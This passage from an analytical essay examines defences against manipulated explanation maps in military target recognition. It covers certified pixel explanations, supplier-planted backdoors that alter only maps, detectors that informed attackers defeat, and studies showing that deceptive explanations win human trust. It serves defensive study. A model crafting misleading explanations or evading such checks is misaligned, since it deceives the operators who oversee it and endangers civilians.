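Even against an uninformed enemy, false alarms limit what a detector can do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 detections are manipulated, and a detector catches nine of them while raising a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest. The operator receives about 59 alarms, of which only nine, or 15 per cent, are correct. Relying on explanation maps is likely to produce more false alarms, because the maps vary so much with ordinary noise.

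### Certificates for individual pixels

An experiment covers only the attacks tried, whereas a certificate covers every possible change up to a stated size. Earlier certificates for explanations gave one number per image, such as the smallest share of top-ranked pixels that must stay at the top, but did not show which ones. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) produced a certificate for each pixel, which an operator could view as an image.

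#### From noisy copies to a guarantee

Their method works with any explainer. It first simplifies the explainer's map by setting the top *K* per cent of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. With *K* = 10, a 224 by 224 pixel image has 5,018 pixels set to 1. The method then makes 100 copies of the image, adds random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.15 to each, and computes a simplified map for every copy.

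Each pixel now has 100 votes. If the evidence shows that it would be a 1 in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies, the program certifies it as important. If it would be a 0 that often, the program certifies it as unimportant. Otherwise the program abstains and colours the pixel grey. The standard threshold is τ = 0.75, and the guarantee holds for all changes to the image whose total size is below

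*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674 means that 75 per cent of the distribution lies below the point 0.674 standard deviations above the mean. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every input value.

The guarantee works because a small change to the image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so no explainer can behave very differently on the old and new copies. If a pixel is important in a share *p* of the old copies, then after a change of length *d* it is still important in at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ) of the new ones. With *p* = 0.75, *d* = 0.10 and σ = 0.15, the bound is Φ(0.674 − 0.667), or 50.3 per cent, just over half. With *d* = 0.15 it would be 37 per cent, and the guarantee would be lost.

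So the majority vote can't change within the radius. A new run on the altered image might still abstain for this pixel, since 50.3 per cent is below the threshold of 75 per cent, but the pixel's true share can't qualify for the opposite certificate. Anani and colleagues word their theorem slightly more strongly, as if the certified value never changed.

A hundred copies are only a sample, so the program also has to limit the probability of an error due to chance, which it sets at 0.001. For a single pixel, a standard test at that level would require the same vote in at least 89 of the 100 copies, and a correction for testing thousands of pixels together would raise the number. The certified share fell to zero when the researchers raised τ to 0.95 because 100 copies were too few for that threshold. A pixel whose true share was exactly 95 per cent would get 100 identical votes with a probability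 of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, which is above the 0.001 limit, so even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify a pixel.

#### How large the certified change is

A radius of 0.10 is very small for an image. Assuming brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who altered all 150,528 colour values equally could change each by only 0.00026, about one-fifteenth of a step on the usual 256-level scale. The attacker could instead change one value by 25 steps, or about 650 values by one step each. An ADV² attack that used its full allowance of 0.031 in every value would move the image a distance of about 12, or 120 times the certified radius.

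Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which need more noise, and most explainers had fewer pixels certified at those radii. A painted panel or a printed patch would change the image by far more than any of these radii. The certificate rules out the faintest digital tampering, which matters when a program compares maps automatically, but it doesn't cover most of the attacks that have worked in experiments.

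#### How many pixels earn a certificate

The researchers tested 12 explainers on five networks, using 100 ImageNet photographs that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. They computed maps for the input pixels and for the network's final spatial layer, where each cell covers a larger part of the picture.

At the input, RISE and LRP had the most certified pixels. RISE covers random parts of the image, records the score each time and combines the masks that left the score high. The gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients and the plain gradient, had almost no certified pixels. All the explainers did better at the final layer, where the coarse maps are steadier. Across all the settings, RISE and LRP gave the best balance of robustness and usefulness.

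A high certified share can be misleading, because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. With *K* = 5, 95 per cent of the pixels in every map are zeros, so an explainer could certify 90 per cent of the image without certifying a single pixel of the target. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation had among the highest certified shares at the final layer of the convolutional networks, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image.

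To catch such cases, Anani and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a square and measured what share of the certified important pixels fell on the correct one. The two gradient methods did no better than chance (25 per cent). RISE, LRP and occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image, were nearly perfect at the input with *K* = 10. The researchers also deleted the certified important pixels and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. At the input, it fell fastest for RISE and LRP, which suggests that the network used the pixels certified for those methods.

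#### What a certified map costs

Producing one certified map requires computing at least 100 ordinary ones. For LRP that means about 100 forward and backward passes through the network, which a workstation can handle for an occasional image. RISE used 6,000 masks for each map, so a certified RISE map takes 600,000 evaluations of the network. At an assumed rate of 2,000 evaluations a second, that would take five minutes. Occlusion, with 729 positions of the square, needs 72,900 evaluations. Anani and colleagues limited their own tests to 100 images because of the computation required.

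The operator would also have to look at the certified map, since the guarantee doesn't cover the ordinary map from a single run. It doesn't cover the label either. If a supplier has trained the network to highlight the middle of every picture, the method will certify that false map because it is stable.

### Checking where a network came from

The usual protection against tampering with a file is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash. If the tester signs the hash of the accepted network, and the drone's software loads only a file that matches, an intruder can't replace the network later without being noticed. A version compressed for an onboard computer has a different hash, so someone has to test and sign it separately.

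A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but it doesn't protect against a supplier who altered the network before signing it. Records of who collected the data and who trained the network narrow down who could have altered it. A buyer could also repeat the training from the same data and code, but this is expensive, and honest runs can produce different networks.

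A manipulated network is easiest to detect by comparing it with a clean copy. In the experiments by Anders and colleagues, the original CIFAR-10 network classified 92.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and the manipulated ones 91.5 to 92.1 per cent. The average squared difference between the original and manipulated networks' outputs was 0.006 to 0.009, which anyone comparing them would notice. On clothing images, it was at most 0.00015. A buyer with a trusted copy could install that copy instead, so the comparison is mainly useful for checking a compressed version against the original. It should include the explanation maps as well as the outputs.

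Without a clean copy, the buyer has only partial tests, none of which can prove that a network of unknown origin is clean. Comparing explainers or adding noise exposes some altered networks. The buyer can also look for an ordinary backdoor by searching for a small pattern that forces many images into one class, but this search would miss a trigger that changes only the explanation map. Explainers that need no access to the network's internals can also be fooled. Dombrowski and colleagues cite a technique by Slack and colleagues that makes a biased classifier look innocuous when LIME or SHAP explains it.

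### Conflicting meanings of robustness

Developers who call an explanation robust may mean quite different things. Noppel and Wressnegger's systematization describes three kinds of attack, and robustness to each requires a different property. Under a prediction-preserving attack, the explanation map should stay the same as long as the label does. An explanation-preserving attack changes the label while leaving the map unchanged, so a robust map should change too. A dual attack changes both, and a robust map should then highlight whatever actually caused the false label.

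A defence can meet one of these requirements by failing another. Suppose a linear classifier for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels has a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 on each of its 150,528 input values. Its gradient map is the list of these weights, so changing the pixels cannot change the map. An attacker who moves each value by 0.03 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.03, or about 4.5, which could easily change the label. The map is perfectly stable under noise but useless against ADV², because it would be identical before and after the attack.

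The two training methods have these opposite aims. Tang and colleagues train the network so that nearby images have similar maps, while the ADV² team train an explainer so that an attacked image has a different map. Pixel certificates share the first aim, because the map stays stable within the radius whether or not the label changes. A designer could in principle require a stable map when the label stays the same and a different map when it changes, but would then have to test for both properties.

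Defences against altered networks face a similar tension. Projection aims to give the same map for any two networks that agree on real images. But an explainer that ignored the network completely would be immune to every altered model and still explain nothing, so a map should also change when someone scrambles the network's weights, a test that guided backpropagation failed.

None of these definitions covers a faithful decoy, because its map is already accurate. Stabilising that map only makes it highlight the plywood turret more reliably, and a certificate for the turret's pixels would be valid. The table compares the defences against this threat and the three others. "Untested" means that the experiments described here didn't include the threat.

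| Defence | Altered pixels | Physical pattern | Altered model | Faithful decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoother network** | Steadier maps under random noise | Untested | No help if the supplier controls training | No help |
| **Training for stable maps** | Partial protection on small images | Untested | No help if the supplier controls training | No help |
| **Training maps to react to attacks** | Exposed ADV² with one explainer | Untested | Untested | No help |
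| **Projection onto real data** | Untested | Untested | Resisted an informed attacker on small images | No help |
| **Several explainers** | Helps until the attacker targets all of them | May reveal a patch that one map misses | Failed against networks trained to fool several | No help |
| **Map-based detector** | Fails if the attacker controls the map | Can reveal a patch not designed to avoid the map | Fell to 66 per cent or less against an informed backdoor | No help |
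| **Pixel certificate** | Proof, but only for very small changes | Changes far too large | Certifies the false map | Certifies the decoy's features |
| **Signed hash** | No help | No help | Stops later replacement, but not a dishonest supplier | No help |

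## Human checks of explanations and the legal duty to verify a target

Researchers scored most of the attacks and defences described so far with software that compared maps cell by cell or pixel by pixel. When an operator checks the explanation instead, a false one does harm only if the operator believes it. The law of war also gives people a role at this stage, because those who plan or decide upon an attack have the duty to verify the target.

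### People who saw misleading explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that their participants would object to, then explained it in a way those participants would like. The study concerned bail in the United States, where a judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial. The researchers showed 47 law students a list of 37 facts about defendants and asked which ones a model should use to predict whether someone would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court, and most wanted it to ignore race and gender.

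Instead, the researchers' model used race and gender but not the jail record or missed court dates, and it predicted correctly for 83 per cent of the defendants in the test data. A program then wrote three explanations of the model, each a short list of if-then rules, under different restrictions on which facts the rules could mention. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations. They then said, with no time limit, whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

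| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Agreement with the model (%) | Would deploy it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The model's real rules** | Included | Left out | 100 | 9.1 |
| **First explanation** | Left out | Left out | 97.3 | 70 |
| **Second explanation** | Included | Included | 98.9 | 10 |
| **Third explanation** | Left out | Included | 98.2 | 88 |

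Each group had only about ten people, so each of the two low figures probably represents a single student. The gap between one in ten and nearly nine in ten is still far too large to be due to chance, though the gap between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be due to it. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The false explanations could match the model so closely because facts about people overlap, as income and tax did in the earlier loan example. A supplier could exploit a similar overlap in a network that recognises launchers by the concrete pads under them. If pads and launch tubes always appear together in the test pictures, the rule "it has launch tubes" reproduces every label the network gives.

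The students judged a whole model, so this experiment is closer to approving a recogniser before purchase than to checking a single detection. But the method of deception would carry over to single detections. The researchers asked the checkers what they wanted to see and then showed it to them. An adversary could get similar information from the recognition guides that armies already publish, which list the features of each vehicle.

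The other six students could explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This result is encouraging, but the test was very small, and the tool gave accurate answers, whereas a dishonest supplier might control the tool as well as the model.

#### Explanations of single answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested explanations of individual answers, which is closer to an operator's task. They recruited 205 people from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

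In about 65 per cent of responses, participants based their trust on the explanation. Average trust in these responses was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants who relied on their own knowledge distinguished wrong answers from right ones much better, with average trust of 4.47 and 5.76 respectively.

Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a persuasive explanation can't tell when the answer is wrong. The comparison probably overstates this effect, because people who know an answer is wrong tend to cite their own knowledge as the reason, so the group citing the explanation is mostly people who had no way to tell. Across all responses, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. The study also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations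 added.

Its results on question difficulty are more useful for target recognition. On easy questions, wrong answers averaged 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions, wrong answers averaged 4.73, 0.2 points higher than right ones. Radar images and distant vehicles are the hard questions for an operator, and developers expect maps to help most with these.

Repeated exposure had a smaller effect. Average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong. After participants had given low scores to ten wrong answers in a row, their trust in the next answer was about 2. Fan and colleagues counted any score of 1 to 3 on a wrong answer as a detection, so the longest runs of detections may come from people who distrust everything. The low trust may therefore not mean that an operator who catches several false maps will start to reject true ones.

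*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) includes a group that saw only the AI's prediction, a comparison their study lacks. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and this difference was clearest when they saw the prediction alone. Explanations made people follow the AI more, but much of the increase came on trials where it was wrong, and overall accuracy didn't improve. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating. Participants who saw the most persuasive explanations also took much longer to respond.

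A second experiment published in May 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), measured false trust, the share of answers participants judged correct that were wrong. Someone who accepts six answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 2/6, or 33 per cent. Each condition had 25 participants, who earned 25 cents for every correct judgement and so had a reason to read carefully. Those who saw explanations, or the model's written reasoning, still accepted more wrong answers.

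This measure resembles the figure a commander would want, the share of approved targets that aren't real targets, but it depends on how many wrong answers the experimenters include. A person with the same habits would score much worse if half the detections were decoys than if one in twenty were, so a laboratory percentage can't be applied to a battlefield.

All four experiments used written explanations and none used decoys. Heatmaps may persuade people less than text because they only mark a region without giving an argument, or more because they look like measurements. Lakkaraju and Bastani set no time limit. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither trained professionals nor time pressure, and suggest treating their estimates as a lower bound for more complex settings. That is plausible for time pressure, but less so for image analysts, who know far more about vehicles than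 online workers know about medicine, because knowledge was the best protection in the same study.

### Explanations as a tool for developers

In a May 2026 review, *Evaluating Explainability in Safety-Critical ATR Systems*, target recognition specialists Buhrmester, Muench, Bulatov and Arens also questioned whether operators should depend on explainers. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI explainability methods insufficient for safety-critical systems, study finds*, they identify spurious explanations and instability under small disturbances as significant limitations of post-hoc methods. They conclude that such methods may be insufficient where the stakes are high, and call for explanations with a firmer basis in causes and physics.

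A causal explanation would have to show that changing a feature changes the label, for instance by editing the launch tubes out of the picture and running the network again. This test would catch many of the unfaithful maps described earlier. It wouldn't catch a decoy, because removing the plywood turret would also change the network's answer. Physics could add new information if it included facts the network doesn't use, such as how strongly a steel hull of that size should reflect radar at that angle.

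Researchers have only begun to study explanations with the people who would use them. *From transparency to trust* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, describes a doctoral project on explaining object detection in defence and reports no results yet. The project starts with a systematic review, followed by an explanation method for detectors that combine infrared and colour images. The method would show how much the detector depends on each sensor as conditions change. A design study will then ask people in different defence roles what they expect from explanations. Finally, an experiment will test whether explanations support justified trust or lead to overreliance when the system's reliability changes.

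The infrared method could be more useful against decoys than a map of a single picture. If a detector labelled a cold object "tank" and the explanation showed that the infrared image had contributed almost nothing, the operator would know to look at that image. The evidence of a decoy would still be the missing heat, which an operator could also find without an explainer by checking both images every time.

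Explanations have a stronger record in development, where engineers have time to follow up a suspicion with a controlled test. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes an example from the MSTAR collection. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter, the radar echo from the ground around the vehicle, which the training and test images shared. Later researchers computed attribution maps for convolutional networks and found that the attribution fell on the clutter for most classes. Others trained a network on the clutter alone, and it still did better than chance.

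In this case the maps were consistent with a fault that researchers had already found by other means, and the clutter-only network provided the firmer evidence. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* applies the same kind of control to ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection. The researchers test recognition from the background alone and from the target alone, and repeat both tests with a large model pretrained on radar images to find out whether newer data and models have solved the problem.

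The findings about clutter also make a map that highlights the ground a less reliable sign of error. The US radar classifier often relied on the background when it was wrong, but other networks on the same benchmark relied on it while scoring well, so their maps would highlight the ground for many correct answers too.

Even in development, maps take a lot of work to use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on recognising military vehicles, notes that they can give insight into individual decisions, but that drawing practical lessons from them is labour-intensive. Someone has to look through many maps to notice, say, that the network fails on vehicles seen from behind in snow. The paper proposes using vision-language models to search for such patterns automatically, but warns that their descriptions may be unreliable because they were trained on little military imagery.

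### The duty to verify and the right to deceive

The main rule on verification is article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives, are not civilians or civilian objects, and are not under special protection. The duty continues after an operator confirms a target, because the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective isn't military.

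The word "feasible" is open to interpretation. Several states declared when they joined the protocol that it means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A crew under fire may therefore have to do less checking than headquarters staff with a day to plan. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the protocol.

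Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A recogniser mostly identifies an object's nature. A civilian lorry may be a lawful target while it carries ammunition to the front, but an identical lorry carrying flour to a village isn't one. The network labels both "lorry", and a faithful explanation map marks the cab and wheels of both.

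The duty to verify also doesn't cover every problem that decoys cause. A drone that hits a plywood tank in an empty field wastes a munition without harming a civilian. The legal risk is much greater when the network labels a farm vehicle as a launcher, or when a decoy stands beside homes. Article 57 prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander who knows that four in ten reported tanks are decoys can hardly anticipate the full advantage of destroying a tank, so an attack that would be proportionate against a confirmed tank might be disproportionate against an unconfirmed one.

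Article 37 permits ruses of war, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy or make him act recklessly, and lists camouflage and decoys among its examples. Inflatable tanks, striped trucks and radar reflectors are therefore generally lawful. But the article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means deliberately betraying his belief that the law protects someone. Pretending to be a civilian in order to open fire is a standard example.

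An attack on a recogniser could come close to the perfidy that article 37 prohibits. A pattern that makes the software overlook a missile launcher resembles ordinary camouflage. But if the pattern makes the software report a civilian truck, and the crew uses that label to get close and attack, a lawyer could argue that they have feigned civilian status. Another lawyer could reply that the launcher still looks like a launcher to any person, and that article 37 concerns the confidence of an adversary, which software may not have. Even if the trick is lawful, the treaty still requires the side using the recogniser to verify its targets before it attacks. An army that relies on explanation maps for this has to expect decoys built to produce convincing maps.

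### Testing the check against an enemy

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its 2023 version requires enough testing to give confidence that these systems will work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. A program that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive if it isn't part of a weapon system.

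By this standard, a test of an explanation check would be too easy if it showed operators only genuine detections and random errors, because an adaptive enemy learns which features the maps highlight and builds them into the next decoy. Testers would need a team to play this enemy, with the same paint, plywood and heat sources the enemy would use, and let it revise its decoys after seeing which ones failed.

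*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by officials in the Pentagon's AI office and colleagues from two research organisations, proposes a way to organise such evidence. Developers state a claim about the system and support it with a structured argument and evidence. The top claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks. Kapusta and colleagues treat explainability as one way to control some risks, since it may help users avoid mishaps. They also call for test teams to attack the system rigorously to find weaknesses.

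For a recogniser with attribution maps, a supporting claim might be that operators approve fewer false targets when they can see the map. The evidence would have to compare operators with and without maps, because showing that the maps are stable or that operators like them wouldn't support the claim. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to maintain such evidence after the system enters service, because updates and changing conditions can alter its performance. Each new type of decoy would be a change in conditions.

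They also describe how separate teams can miss a problem. A cybersecurity team may look for familiar software flaws but not altered images, while a safety board approves the mechanical parts without considering what a hostile patch could make the machine do. Explanation checks could miss problems in a similar way if one team tests the explainer's mathematics, another tests the operators on unmanipulated maps, and nobody tests the operators on maps an enemy has influenced.

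In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should evaluate the model together with its interface, its operators, the command structure and the pace of work. Their essay covers software, including language models, that helps armed forces find and rank targets. It doesn't discuss attribution maps. They cite reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, about 340 a day, and that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. An operator who spent ten of those seconds reading an attribution map would have ten left for the photograph and everything else.

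A suitable trial would also have to be fairly large. Suppose operators without maps approve 30 per cent of decoys, and developers hope maps will reduce this to 20 per cent. Researchers would need about 290 decisions about decoys in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level. They would need more if each operator made many of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The trial would also have to count the real targets that operators rejected and the civilian vehicles they approved.

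### Whether a map can count towards verification

Shoker and Dorsey argue that where technology makes additional precautions feasible, it can raise the standard that an armed force has to meet. This argument would apply to maps if trials showed that they help operators catch civilian vehicles mislabelled as military ones. A commander who had the maps and ignored them would then have difficulty claiming to have done everything feasible. Maps also cost less than sending a second aircraft. Stored with the other records of a strike, they could help investigators work out why the software made a mistake.

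In this role, an implausible map would be a reason to delay and look again, as with the FCAS demonstrator's option to mark a detection for investigation. A plausible map would not count in favor of an attack. The duty to verify protects civilians from mistaken attacks, so even weak evidence fits that duty well if it can only hold an attack back.

The case against counting a map as verification is that it adds no independent observation of the target. If a headquarters requires two sources before a strike, the map can't count as the second, even though it appears as a separate item on the screen, because it comes from the same picture and network as the detection. In the earlier invented example, a plausible map hardly raised the chance that a reported tank was real, and a certificate for the map would not have changed that.

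People may also do fewer other checks once they have seen a plausible map. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a recogniser labels 1,000 vehicles as military, but 50 of them are civilian. A check with a second sensor would catch half of the civilian vehicles. The map looks wrong for 20 of the 50 civilian vehicles and for 95 of the 950 military ones.

| Check | Civilian vehicles wrongly approved |
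|---|---|
| **Second sensor only** | 25 |
| **Map only** | 30 |
| **Both, if their errors are independent** | 15 |

The map saves ten civilian vehicles if operators use it in addition to the sensor, but five more are lost if they use it instead of the sensor. The second outcome is a real concern because, in the experiments, written explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. The experiments don't show how often trained operators would skip the second check, and a rule requiring the sensor every time could prevent them from skipping it.

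Under a rule that lets operators use maps only as a reason to hold back, they would also delay 95 of the 950 attacks on real targets in this example, and many of those targets would probably be camouflaged or dug-in vehicles. An enemy who learned of the rule could use a prediction-preserving attack to make the map of a real launcher look wrong, so that the operator hesitates while the launcher drives away.
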